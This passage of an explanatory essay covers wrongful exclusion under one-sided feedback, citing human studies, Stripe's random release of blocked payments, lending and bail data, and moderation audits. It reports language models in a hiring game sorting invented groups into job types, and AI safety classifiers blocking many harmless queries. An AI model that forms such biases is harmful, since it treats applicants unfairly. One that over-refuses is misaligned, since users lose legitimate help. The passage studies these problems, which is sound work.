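Psychologists study the same situation with approach-avoid tasks. A participant chooses whether to take each item and sees its payoff only after taking it, so someone who wrongly avoids a good item never learns that it is good. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review chapter, covers experiments where this mechanism can explain risk aversion and mistrust. Mistrust is the closer parallel to oversight, because people avoid dealing with those they expect to cheat them. Denrell also cites a study of online reviews, where buyers avoid badly reviewed products and therefore write few new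 reviews of them, so a bad rating lasts longer than a good one.

People may avoid a good option because they stopped getting feedback on it, or because they rely on small samples, judging it by a handful of outcomes even when they have seen many more. An option that usually pays nothing and occasionally pays a lot will look poor in most small samples, so people who judge this way will avoid it even with full information. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by also showing participants the payoffs of the options they left. If they then return to good options, missing feedback was holding them back, but if they still stay away, they are giving too much weight to a few outcomes. The cause affects the choice of remedy, since re-tests help an overseer that lacks evidence but do little for one that misreads it.

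Avoidance can also begin without a bad outcome. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) simulated a chooser that picks a partner from one of four groups in each of 40 rounds. Members of every group helped 90% of the time. The chooser used Thompson sampling and began with no preference, yet it ended up picking partners mostly from one group and rating that group above the others.

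At the start, the chooser considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely for each group, and picks each group with a probability of 25%. Suppose it picks the red group and gets help. Its estimate for red rises from 0.5 to 0.67, while the other three stay at 0.5, and the chance of picking red again rises to 40%. A second success raises the estimate to 0.75 and the chance to 50%. After ten successes in a row, the chance is 79%. The chooser becomes less likely to try the other groups, even though it has no evidence against them. If the first pick had failed, the chance of picking red next would have dropped to 10%, so this chooser doesn't rule a group out after one failure.

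When Bai and colleagues gave the groups very different success rates (10%, 30%, 50% and 90%), Thompson sampling found the best group and estimated most of the groups accurately. When the groups were equal, choosing at random produced more accurate estimates than Thompson sampling did. The false ranking therefore came from applying a sensible method to options that were all good.

Bai and colleagues then ran two online experiments with 2,404 participants in total. In a fictional town, participants chose helpers for a small business from four invented groups. Each success earned one point, worth one cent. After 40 rounds, participants estimated how many times out of 100 each group would earn them a point. They showed the same pattern as the simulation, although the groups themselves did not differ.

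A later version, Bai, Griffiths and Fiske's *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes with Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* (2025), turned the task into hiring. Participants filled jobs such as doctor, lawyer, childcare aide and janitor, and tended to give different kinds of job to different groups. Afterwards they rated some groups as more competent or more caring than others. Changing the cost of exploration reduced the bias, which is good evidence that reluctance to explore caused it.

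### Language models in the hiring game

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language models play the hiring game. Each model acted as a consultant to the mayor of Toma City. In each of 40 rounds, it was given one vacancy and four applicants, one from each group. It picked an applicant and was immediately told whether the hire had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job. Wu and colleagues ran 30 games for each combination of model and prompt style, and compared the results with those of 200 people who had played the same game.

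They sorted the 20 jobs into four types and measured how far each group became confined to particular types:

stratification index = 2 − average over groups of [−Σ *p* log₂ *p*]

Here *p* is the share of a group's hires that went to a given job type, and the sum runs over the four types. The index is 0 if every group's hires are spread evenly over the types, 1 if each group's hires are split evenly between two types, and 2 if every group works in only one type. Random assignment scores about 0.25 instead of 0 because a group gets only about ten hires per game, and chance seldom spreads so few evenly.

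| Chooser | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B, asked to reason first | 0.89 |
| Average of the frontier models | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Within each model family, newer and larger models stratified more. Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as the older Claude 3 Haiku, which scored near chance. The order was reversed on BBQ, a standard benchmark that tests for social bias one question at a time, where the models that stratified most in the game looked fairest. An evaluator who tests an overseer only on single decisions will miss this stratification, because it appears only when the overseer acts on its own earlier results.

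The study appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026. Yildirim (2026), in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, reports that the published version covers 15 models and that o3 is still the most stratified. According to Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem*, the newest models in the study were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the models scored 65% above people. The earlier 1.39 is also about 65% above 0.84, so the newer models do not seem to have changed the overall result.

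A model might have associated the invented names with certain jobs before the game began. To check this, Wu and colleagues gave models single vacancies with no history, 400 per model and prompt, and computed the index for the pooled choices. The scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.23, and Wu and colleagues took this as evidence against prior preferences because the random baseline was 0.25. But that baseline is for games with 40 hires. With 400 hires spread evenly over the groups, random choice would score only about 0.02. The highest score, 0.23, came from Claude Sonnet 4 answering directly, and under that prompt its assignments of groups to jobs also varied least from game to game. Part of its score of 1.79 therefore probably reflects prior preferences. For most of the other models, the assignments differed about as much between games as they did for people, which suggests that these models learned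 their patterns during play.

### What reduced the effect

Wu and colleagues tried a long series of changes:

| Change | Effect on stratification |
|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason before answering | Usually a small drop, often not statistically significant |
| Raising the temperature, which makes outputs more random, to 1.5 | No significant drop in three of four models |
| Dropping the points and moving the task to refugee resettlement or military placement | Still high, averaging 1.13 and 1.26 |
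| Cutting every success rate from 90% to 10% | Large drops for some models and prompts |
| Adding each candidate's age and education (resettlement task) | Average drop of 0.70 |
| Adding each candidate's hair colour and tattoo shape (resettlement task) | Average drop of 0.42 |
| Asking the model to be fair, or describing fairness as its own or the town's value | Partial and inconsistent |
| Paying a bonus for variety | Most models fell below the random baseline |

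Raising the temperature changes how a model picks its words but doesn't give it a reason to explore neglected groups. The results for age and education are more useful to a designer. A model with relevant facts about each candidate can explain successes and failures by something other than group membership, and most models given such facts moved close to random assignment between groups. An overseer that sees an account's full history may likewise be slower to rule out everyone who shares one feature with a past offender.

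The bonus worked best by far. For each hire, the model received an extra 1/(1 + *n*) points, where *n* was the number of people from that group it had already hired for that type of job. The first hire from a group therefore earned one extra point, the second half a point, and so on. Over ten vacancies of one type, always choosing the same group would earn about 2.9 bonus points, while spreading the hires over all four groups would earn about 6.7. The difference is more than 40% of the nine points that a model could expect from successful hires. The experiment therefore shows that models explore when the bonus for doing so is large, but it doesn't show how small a bonus would be enough.

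Wu and colleagues tested another drawback of the bonus. When each group really was best suited to one type of job, the bonus lowered the success rate because it penalised correct choices. It depends only on how often the model has chosen a group, not on how those choices turned out. An overseer given this bonus would keep assigning tasks to an agent that had failed fifty times, though the bonus would shrink with each trial.

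### What the hiring game implies for an overseer

Tech Brew illustrates the study with a model that is told a doctor from one group has failed, stops hiring doctors from that group and offers its members janitor jobs instead. This closely resembles a wrongful ban, but it can't be the usual route to stratification in this game. With a 90% success rate, the chance that the first hires in all four job types succeed is 0.9⁴, or 66%. In about two games out of three, a model can therefore settle on one group for each type of job without any of those first choices failing. Most of the groups it neglects are passed over without having failed, because another group succeeded first.

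The version with a 10% success rate fits this account. When almost every hire fails, no group builds a record good enough for the model to stick with, so it keeps trying others. Llama 4 Maverick scored only 0.31 in that version when asked to reason first. GPT-4o fell below the random threshold when answering directly, but its score rose to 0.82 when each job had a more realistic success rate, between 6% and 87%. Frequent failure can make a model look open-minded when it must hire someone, but an overseer that can block everyone doesn't have to keep looking.

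Stratification also doesn't lower the model's score in the main game, because every applicant succeeds 90% of the time and every allocation therefore scores the same on average. The models could not have known this, but once a model has found an option that succeeds 90% of the time, searching further can raise its success rate by at most ten percentage points. Stopping early is therefore reasonable if only the score matters, but it harms the groups that never get the better jobs. A high index shows that a model narrows its choices quickly, which doesn't mean that it judges badly.

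In another version, the choice did affect the score. Each group had a 90% success rate at one type of job and rates of 85%, 80% and 75% at the others. After 40 rounds, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash which group was best at each type. The models named the right group 26.3% of the time, close to the 25% expected by chance. But 40 rounds include only ten vacancies of each type, so even a chooser that divided them evenly would see two or three hires per group and name the right group only about a third of the time. The models' failure to learn is clearer with 80 rounds. An even division would then raise that figure to about 39%, but the models stayed at 26.2%, although they knew how many rounds they had.

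All these choosers had to pick someone every round and learned the result immediately. Real overseers can refuse everybody, and they often wait months for an outcome, if they get one at all. The game is good evidence that language models narrow their choices early, but weak evidence about how they treat an option after it has failed.

### Language models in plain bandit tasks

The narrowing also occurs outside experiments with invented ethnic groups. Wu and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025 in which language models playing simple bandit games tended to fixate on whichever option first gave a reward, even when another was better. Those models are now old, but the two 2026 studies described earlier, Choi and colleagues' delegation experiment and *Rigidity in LLM Bandits*, suggest the same tendency.

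The trend in the hiring game suggests that greater capability may not fix this problem. Wu and colleagues argue that stronger models draw more precise inferences from past outcomes, so a success leads them to repeat a choice where a weaker model might have picked almost at random. Some of the older models' apparent willingness to explore may have been noise. But a stronger model can also follow an instruction to re-test, or run a standard exploration algorithm if it has the tools. None of these experiments shows how well models do this when an operator asks. The evaluator should therefore test the overseer with its actual prompt, memory and tools, since a result for the bare model may not carry over.

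### A test with planted failures

We still need to measure how an overseer responds when an option performs poorly. An evaluator can give the overseer equally good options, make one fail early, and count how often the overseer tries that option again.

Suppose the overseer assigns tasks to four agents, A to D, and each agent has a 70% chance of succeeding on any task. The evaluator starts every run with a record of two tasks per agent. In the control condition, each agent has one success and one failure. In the planted condition, C has two failures and the other records are unchanged. An agent with a 70% success rate would fail two tasks in a row about 9% of the time, so C's record is plausible. The overseer then assigns 60 more tasks, with outcomes drawn at random, and the evaluator notes whether C ever gets another task. The evaluator should rotate which agent has the planted failures and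 the order in which the agents appear, so that a preference for a name or position isn't mistaken for distrust.

The control condition is essential because, as happened in the hiring game, a chooser that sticks with early successes will ignore some agents for the whole run even when the agents have equal records. Only the difference between the two conditions measures the effect of the failures.

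Two further conditions help to explain the result. In one, the overseer also sees how C would have done on every task it didn't get. In the other, C really is poor and succeeds only 30% of the time. Results might look like this, with invented figures:

| Condition | Runs in which C gets another task | C's share of the last 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 70% | 25% |
| Two planted failures | 20% | 6% |
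| Two planted failures, all of C's outcomes shown | 65% | 22% |
| Two failures, and C really is poor | 20% | 1% |

This overseer gives up early, since two unlucky failures cut C's chance of getting another task from 70% to 20%. That chance recovers almost fully when the overseer can see C's outcomes, so the overseer lacks evidence, and scheduled re-tests should help. If the third row had stayed near 20%, the overseer would be keeping its first judgment despite the evidence, and the designer would have to change how the overseer weighs outcomes.

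The first column can't be used to tell a good agent from a poor one. Until C gets another task, the overseer has seen the same two failures in either case, so it must be equally likely to return to C. The second column shows whether the overseer learns after returning. A good C should regain a fair share of the work, and a poor C should lose it again. Without the last condition, an overseer that assigned tasks at random would appear to do very well.

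The evaluator can compare the overseer with two simple algorithms, the greedy rule and Thompson sampling. The greedy rule never returns to C, as with agent A in the earlier two-agent example. Thompson sampling, starting from a prior that favors no particular success rate, gives C about a 5% chance of the first new task, against 25% in the control. That chance changes as the other agents' records grow, so the evaluator should simulate the whole run. If the overseer behaves like the greedy rule, someone else needs to order its re-tests. If it returns to C about as often as Thompson sampling does, it isn't giving up unusually early, though the designer may still want more re-tests if wrongful exclusions seriously harm the people excluded.

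Repeating the test with one, three and five planted failures shows roughly how many the overseer tolerates. The designer can compare that number with the ban threshold the system is supposed to use. If the overseer never returns to C in 30 runs, its true rate of returning could still be nearly 10%. A difference between two conditions with 30 runs each has a margin of error of up to about 25 percentage points. With 200 runs per condition, that margin falls to about 10 points.

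An overseer that bans accounts needs a version of the test in which it can block every account. The overseer repeatedly reviews the same set of equally safe accounts and allows or blocks each one, and a blocked account produces no outcome. The evaluator plants two false alarms on some of the accounts and counts how many of those accounts the overseer ever reopens. If the system has no way to reopen an account, the count will be zero and the test is unnecessary.

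The test should give the overseer the same kind of memory it has in operation. An overseer that sees the full tally may take into account that C has had only two tasks. If it relies on its own notes from earlier sessions, "C failed both tasks" can become "C is unreliable", and the notes no longer show how few tasks C was given. Running the test with each kind of memory shows whether the notes contribute to the problem.

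Wu and colleagues published their prompts and code, so an evaluator can adapt the hiring game by replacing the first few random outcomes with scripted ones. Changing the names of the town and the groups would be wise, because newer models may have been trained on the study. Human reviewers can take the same test on a mock queue, but each person can do far fewer runs, so the evaluator would have to pool a team's results and would learn little about any one reviewer.

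## Measuring wrongful exclusions by releasing a random sample

Planted failures show how readily an overseer gives up, but not how many safe users, payments or agents a running system is shutting out. The system's own records can't show this either, because it only gets feedback on what it lets through. A fraud filter's log lists every payment it blocked, but not which of them were legitimate, because cardholders only dispute payments that went through.

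*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term *selective labels* for the outcomes recorded under one-sided feedback. Medicine has a similar problem called verification bias. Estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong when only the patients whom doctors selected for further examination get a definite diagnosis (*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, 2026).

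D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes consulting for a company that made very small loans and wanted to know whether a model could do better than its loan officers. Where the model was stricter than the officers, D'Amour could check its decisions, because the officers had made the loan and the company knew whether the borrower had repaid. Where the model was more lenient, no loan had been made, so there was no repayment to check. Old records can therefore show whether a stricter overseer would have avoided some bad approvals, but not whether a more lenient one would have avoided wrongful exclusions. Appeals don't supply the missing evidence, because users choose whether to make them.

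### Why the next model can be worse

The missing outcomes also affect the next version of the overseer, because engineers usually train it on whatever the current version allowed. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a conference talk published in May 2018, gives an example from the payments company Stripe, where the speaker, Manapat, was a manager. Engineers train a fraud model on payments from January to September 2013, check it on payments from October, and start blocking every payment that scores above 50 out of 100. A year later they repeat the procedure with the same features, algorithm and amount of data. The new model does much worse on the October check and also does badly in live use.

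Criminals do adapt, but Manapat says that this doesn't explain such a large drop. The second model learned from payments that the first model had already filtered. In the abstract of an earlier, 2015 version of the talk, Manapat wrote that the filtered data contain far fewer examples of fraud, and that a model trained on them will be biased towards the kinds of fraud the first model missed.

Suppose 1,000 payments arrive through services that hide the buyer's location, and 600 of them are fraudulent. The first model blocks 690, including 590 of the frauds. The remaining 310 payments include only 10 frauds, or about 3%. A new model trained on those 310 will treat a hidden location as nearly harmless. Once it replaces the first model, it will let through frauds like the 590 that the first model blocked.

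Retraining on filtered data doesn't always make a model worse from one version to the next. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) simulated a lender that retrained its model 500 times, each time on all the loans it had approved so far. The model improved as the data grew, perhaps because the lender kept its older records. Even so, the share of its approved loans that went bad was on average 6 percentage points higher than for a model trained on every applicant's outcome. Judging by approved loans alone, the lender would have expected about 1.4% of future approvals to go bad, but among new applicants about 21% of approvals did.

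Insurers have the reverse problem, because they learn whether a claim is fraudulent only if they investigate it. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that an insurer that investigates only the most suspicious claims can learn the wrong signs of fraud. It recommends picking claims at random, with each claim's chance of being picked proportional to its predicted probability of fraud.

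### How Stripe released payments at random

Stripe's answer was *random release*, which means letting through a known random share of the cases the overseer would have blocked, to see their outcomes. In the simplest version Manapat describes, the filter scores each payment. If the score is above 50, the software lets the payment through with a probability of 5%. It records the score, what the normal policy would have done, the probability of release and what it actually did. Stripe then waits to see whether the cardholder disputes the payment.

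The next step is *inverse probability weighting*, which counts each released case as one divided by its chance of release. A payment with a 5% chance counts as 20, so it stands for itself and for 19 similar payments that stayed blocked. Manapat illustrates this with made-up figures for a million payments:

| Score | Payments | Outcomes seen | Good | Fraudulent | Weight | Estimated good | Estimated fraudulent |
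|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 890,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 890,000 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 80,000 |

*Precision* is the share of blocks that are correct, here 80,000 out of 100,000, or 0.80. *Recall* is the share of all fraud that the filter catches, here 80,000 out of 90,000, or 0.89. Stripe needs the released payments to calculate either figure.

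The same figures give two rates of wrongful exclusion. One in five blocked payments is good, but the filter blocks only 20,000 of the 910,000 good payments, or 2.2%. A company can truthfully publish either rate, and the second will nearly always look better because most payments are good.

With 5,000 released payments, the 95% margin of error on the share of wrongful blocks is about one percentage point either way. The estimate is reliable only if the payments are released at random. If a reviewer had picked the 5,000 that looked safest, a larger share of them would have been good than of the other 95,000, and weighting each released payment by 20 would have multiplied the error.

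Stripe used the same weights for training. It trained the new model only on payments that had gone through, but counted each released payment 20 times, which restored the balance between ordinary payments and the kinds the old filter had removed.

The log can also show how a different threshold would have performed. Manapat's small example has four payments with known outcomes:

| Score | Chance of going through | Outcome | Weight |
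|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | good | 1 |
| 45 | 1 | fraudulent | 1 |
| between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | good | 4 |
| 65 | 0.2 | fraudulent | 5 |

With the threshold at 50, the filter would block a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraudulent, so precision is 0.56. Recall is 5 out of 6, or 0.83. Raising the threshold to 62 would let the good payment through but no more fraud, so precision would rise to 1 and recall would stay the same. Four payments are too few to support a conclusion, but with millions of rows Stripe could compare any number of thresholds and new models on the same data, without running a separate live trial for each.

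### The sloping release curve

With a flat release rate of 5%, many of the released payments are almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat imagines a risk team that lets the engineers lose $10,000 a month to deliberate releases. He argues that, whatever the budget, they should spend most of it near the threshold, where the filter's predictions are least certain. Stripe therefore made the chance of release fall as the score rose. It was highest just above 50, and at a score of 100 it might be one in 1,000 or one in 10,000.

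The disadvantage is that a few payments get enormous weights. If *n* good payments each have a probability *p* of release, the weighted estimate of *n* has a standard error of √(*n*(1 − *p*)/*p*), which grows quickly as *p* approaches zero. Take Manapat's 100,000 high-scoring payments and suppose that they divide like this:

| | Scores 50 to 80 | Scores above 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Good payments | 18,000 | 2,000 |
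| Fraudulent payments | 42,000 | 38,000 |
| Flat release rate | 5% | 5% |
| Sloping release rate | 10% | 0.1% |

Both schemes let through about 4,000 frauds. The flat rate estimates the number of good payments blocked (20,000) with a margin of error of about 1,200 either way, compared with about 2,900 for the sloping rate. More than 90% of the sloping scheme's variance comes from the 2,000 good payments with scores above 80. On average it releases two of these, and each adds 1,000 to the estimate. About one time in seven it releases none, and the estimate then includes no wrongful blocks above 80.

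The sloping rate is more accurate, however, for payments that score between 50 and 80, with a margin of about 800 instead of 1,150. That makes it better for an engineer deciding whether to move the threshold slightly, but it is worse for an auditor who wants the total number of wrongful blocks.

When Stripe tracked precision and recall over a moving 90-day window, the figures jumped whenever a released payment with a very high weight entered or left the window. Manapat suggests measuring the uncertainty by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing many random samples from the logged rows, allowing repeats, and recalculating the result each time. That works if the log has enough rows of each kind. If no good payment with a very high score happened to go through, resampling can't produce one, and the error bars will be too narrow.

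### What Stripe reports now

The talk is eight years old, and Stripe has since replaced the models it describes. Senthil Nathan's 2018 talk on the same filter, *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, also lists this kind of evaluation among the problems Stripe had solved. Stripe's more recent publications give results without explaining how it measures them. *How we built it*, from about 2023, puts the share of legitimate payments wrongly blocked at 0.1%, and *Optimizing payments at scale*, a 2026 guide, puts it at less than 0.05%. That fits the claim in *Updates to Radar for LPMs and Billing coverage and pricing (October 2026)* that false positives have halved in three years.

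The 2026 guide describes a method for choosing between blocking a payment and milder measures, such as an extra identity check, but it doesn't mention random release. Stripe may still release some blocked payments at random, since any figure for wrongly blocked payments depends on an estimate of how those payments would have turned out.

A filter that wrongly blocks only 0.05% of good payments can still produce many wrongful blocks relative to correct ones. According to the 2023 article, roughly one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. A million payments would therefore include about 1,000 frauds, and the filter would block about 500 good payments. Even if it caught every fraud, about a third of its blocks would be wrongful.

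### Loans approved without a score

The lender Monedo went further than Stripe and approved some applicants without using its scoring model. Kozodoi and colleagues had data on applications for its small loans in Spain, of which it had accepted 39,579 in the normal way, rejected 18,047 and approved 1,967 at random. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), an earlier paper on the same data, explains that the random group includes people whom the model would normally have rejected.

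A loan counted as bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row. Of the normally accepted loans, 39% went bad, compared with 66% in the random group. The model was therefore screening out a lot of risk. But 34% of the random group repaid, and a lender that accepts few applicants must be rejecting some people like them.

Kozodoi and colleagues don't report how many rejections were wrongful, but their figures allow a rough estimate. They put Monedo's usual acceptance rate at 20% to 40%. At 20%, 100 applicants would include 34 who would repay, and the lender would accept about 12 of those. It would reject the other 22, so 27% of its 80 rejections would be wrongful. At a 40% acceptance rate, 16% would be. Across this range, 28% to 64% of the applicants who would have repaid got no loan. This assumes that all three percentages describe the same stream of applicants, which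 may not be true.

Random approval gives the lender information about every kind of applicant, including those no model would accept, so the lender can use the results to test any future model. The experiment was expensive because about 1,300 of the 1,967 loans went bad. It also measured repayment only under the conditions of that time, and a group that makes up 1% of applicants would have contributed only about 20 loans.

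A cheaper approach is to guess the missing outcomes. Kozodoi and colleagues assigned each rejected applicant a random outcome, using the probability of default predicted by an existing model, and averaged the results over many draws to estimate a standard measure of accuracy, the chance that a model ranks a random bad applicant as riskier than a random good one. The typical error in this estimate was about 0.12 using accepted loans alone and about 0.01 with the guessed outcomes. They could measure these errors only because Monedo had made the random loans.

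*SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) takes a similar shortcut with payments at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. A language model gives each payment a risk level from 1 to 5, and the system blocks levels 4 and 5. To judge whether it could safely release some level 4 payments, the system checks how similar level 3 payments turned out. This risks no extra fraud, but it assumes that payments at the two levels are alike. The comparison also gives no information about wrongful blocks at level 5.

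### Comparing strict and lenient judges

Courts sometimes provide random variation without running an experiment. If a court assigns bail cases to judges at random, every judge gets a similar mix of defendants, but some judges release more of them than others. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two judges decide 1,000 cases each:

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 800 |
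| Released, then broke bail conditions | 70 | 110 |
| Released, then kept to them | 630 | 690 |
| Detained, so outcome unknown | 300 | 200 |

Because defendants were assigned at random, both judges saw about the same number of safe defendants. The lenient judge released 60 more of them, so the strict judge must have wrongly detained 60 more. Neither judge's total is known, because anywhere from none to all of the 200 people the lenient judge detained could have been safe. The strict judge therefore wrongly detained between 60 and 260 people.

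D'Amour explains a general form of this result by Ben-Michael and colleagues. If two decision systems are in real use and cases are assigned to them at random, researchers can calculate the difference between their error rates without knowing either rate. If an AI system has only made recommendations, they can calculate only upper and lower limits on that difference. The gap between the limits grows with the share of cases that people refused and the AI would have allowed.

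Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences in leniency to test an algorithm against human judges, with a method they call *contraction*. In this example, the analyst would start with the 800 defendants whom the lenient judge released and remove the 100 whom the algorithm rates as riskiest. If fewer than 70 of the remaining 700 broke their conditions, the algorithm did better than the strict judge at the same release rate. The method can't test an algorithm that would release more than 800, because nobody knows how the others would have behaved.

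We can conclude that the lenient judge released the same 700 people plus another 100, of whom 60 were safe, only if the judges rank defendants in the same order and differ just in their cutoff for release. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026) gives a counterexample with judges who decide whether people were negligent. Each judge sees 600 negligent people and 400 careful ones. One judge finds 590 people liable, of whom 20 were careful. Another finds 510 liable, of whom 180 were careful. The first judge finds more people liable but makes far fewer wrongful findings of liability, because that judge is better at telling the two groups apart.

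A platform can create the same kind of evidence by randomly assigning each account to one of two ban thresholds or classifier versions. It will learn which of the two wrongly bans more accounts, and by how many, but nothing about accounts that both would ban.

### Audits of content moderation and AI safety classifiers

*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists content moderation among the fields with selective labels, but platforms usually audit their removals rather than releasing a sample of them. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that staff sample content the company has acted against and judge again whether it broke the rules. Two people may review an item, and a third settles any disagreement. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* published the results for the first time. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision at the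 end of the first half of 2026 was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

Roughly one action in twelve was therefore a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also says that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in a quarter, but this percentage is out of all content rather than out of the actions Meta took. If there were hundreds of billions of items, 0.1% would be hundreds of millions.

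An audit is safe, takes few resources, and works well when the evidence survives, as a deleted post does. But it only measures whether the decision followed the rule, so it doesn't show whether the exclusion prevented any harm. An appeal in which someone only rereads the flagged post has the same limitation.

Developers of AI safety classifiers publish even less about wrongful blocks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that stops a model from helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Its developers ran it in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. This design is promising because the classifier doesn't cut off flagged conversations, so reviewers can see how they continue. But the paper doesn't report how many of the flagged queries were harmless.

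According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries and diverted them to a less capable model, despite knowing that many were harmless. In August 2026, after consulting experts and rewriting the classifier's rules, Anthropic reported about 85% fewer diverted queries in testing. This figure compares how strict the two classifiers are, so it doesn't measure how many harmless queries the new one still blocks.

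Outsiders have measured some wrongful blocks by asking questions they know are harmless. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. If the higher score leaves out the refused questions, the safeguards blocked about 40% of the set. Such a test puts nobody at risk, but exam questions aren't typical of what users ask, so the result is weak evidence of the error rate in real use.

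No platform or AI developer appears to have published, in 2025 or 2026, the results of letting through a random sample of content or queries that its classifier would have blocked, though companies may do this privately. The closest recent work, *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026), simulates random audits on existing fraud data. In Deng's scheme, a company may automate a decision only while recent audits support it, and analysts review everything else. Too few audits delay automation, while too many take up the analyst time that automation was meant to save.

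### How the measurement goes wrong

Random release provides no information about cases that have no chance of release. Suppose, in the sloping curve example, that Stripe never released payments that scored above 80. The weighted estimate would be about 18,000 wrongful blocks, with a small margin of error, and it would miss the other 2,000. An accurate report would give a range of 18,000 to 58,000, since any of the 40,000 payments above 80 could be good. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that standard statistical corrections often fail with selective labels, even if the records include everything that influenced the decisions. Weighting makes rare cases count for more, so it can't correct for a kind of case that never occurs in the data. The same gap appears if an earlier filter turns people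 away before the overseer sees them.

It can also take two months for someone to dispute a fraudulent payment, which looks good until then, so Manapat waits 60 days before using the data. In his example, 4,000 of the 5,000 released payments are fraudulent. If Stripe counted them when only half of the disputes had come in, 3,000 would look good, and the estimated share of wrongful blocks would be 60% instead of 20%.

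Waiting makes the outcomes complete but out of date. Deng proves that without some assumption about how fast things change, past audits can't put any limit on the current error rate, because the same records are compatible with every current decision being right or every one being wrong. Deng's solution is to decide in advance how much change to allow for. Suppose audits show that at most 20% of blocks were wrongful, the outcomes are two months old on average, and the manager allows for a change of one percentage point a month. The limit for current blocks is then 22%. If the manager allows for too little change, this limit no longer holds.

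A sample that is large enough overall can still be too small for the groups that matter most. If a platform releases 50 accounts whose owners write in a particular language and none turns out to be safe, up to about 6% of the banned accounts in that group could still be safe. If 10 of the 50 are safe, the estimate is 20%, give or take 11 percentage points. Repeated attempts by one person aren't independent, so they make the sample smaller than it looks. And if each attempt has a separate 5% chance of release, a criminal who tries a stolen card 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. Manapat recommends making one random decision per checkout session, but a criminal can start new sessions, so one decision per card or per account may be safer.

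Finally, people may behave differently if they know about the release. A banned user who gets an account back knows that something has changed, unlike a shopper whose payment goes through when the filter would normally have blocked it. The swindler may behave well until the trial is over, and the bicycle seller may be too nervous to post at all. The platform can avoid this by withholding some bans at random instead of lifting them later. When an account gets its second flag, the software would leave it open with a probability of 5%, without telling the user. Moderators who later judge the account shouldn't know either, because they might look harder for violations.

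## Deciding how much to re-test and which cases first

A random sample shows how many exclusions are wrongful, but not which excluded accounts the platform should try again. Every re-test has some downside, and most excluded options may well be unsafe, so the designer has to weigh that downside against what a test might recover.

### When a single re-test is worth its cost

Re-test an excluded option when

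*q* × *a* × *B* > (1 − *q*) × (*h* + *b* × *L*) + *c*

The left side is the expected gain, where *q* is the chance that the option is safe, *a* is the chance that a safe option passes the test, and *B* is the value of restoring it. The right side is the expected loss. An unsafe option does harm *h* during the test. If it passes, which happens with probability *b*, the overseer readmits it and it causes a further loss *L*. Running the test uses resources worth *c*.

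Suppose the test is a month of restricted posting for a banned seller, with the invented values *a* = 0.9, *B* = 100, *h* = 5, *b* = 0.05, *L* = 200 and *c* = 1. If *q* is 0.2, the gain is 18 and the cost is 0.8 × (5 + 10) + 1 = 13, so the platform should test. If *q* is 0.1, the gain is 9 and the cost is 14.5, so it should not. The gain equals the cost when *q* is about 0.15.

If 200 of 1,000 banned accounts are safe (*q* = 0.2), the platform restores 180 of them and gains 18,000. The 800 unsafe accounts cause 4,000 of harm during testing, and the 40 that pass cause another 8,000 afterwards. Testing costs 1,000, which leaves a net gain of 5,000. At *q* = 0.1, the same programme has a net loss of 5,500.

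The result depends heavily on *b*, which is also hard to estimate. At *q* = 0.2, the test stops being worthwhile if the pass rate for unsafe accounts rises from 5% to more than about 8%. A swindler who knows about the test can probably pass more often than that. If half of all unsafe accounts pass, the test is worthwhile only when the account is more likely safe than not.

The designer can estimate *q* from random releases, but an average over all exclusions can be misleading. In the earlier fraud example, the 20% average combined 30% for scores between 50 and 80 with 5% for scores above 80. If banned accounts divide in the same way, a designer relying on the average would test all of them and lose money on the tests of accounts scoring above 80.

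The rule also affects the original ban. An account banned at *p*∗ = 0.5 still has an even chance of being safe, so with these figures restricted posting is worth trying immediately. A full ban makes sense only when *q* is below about 15%. If the account fails the restricted-posting test, *q* falls from 50% to about 10%, or from 20% to 2.6% for an account that started there. Both results are below the threshold, so a second test isn't worthwhile unless something changes.

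### Whose gains and losses count

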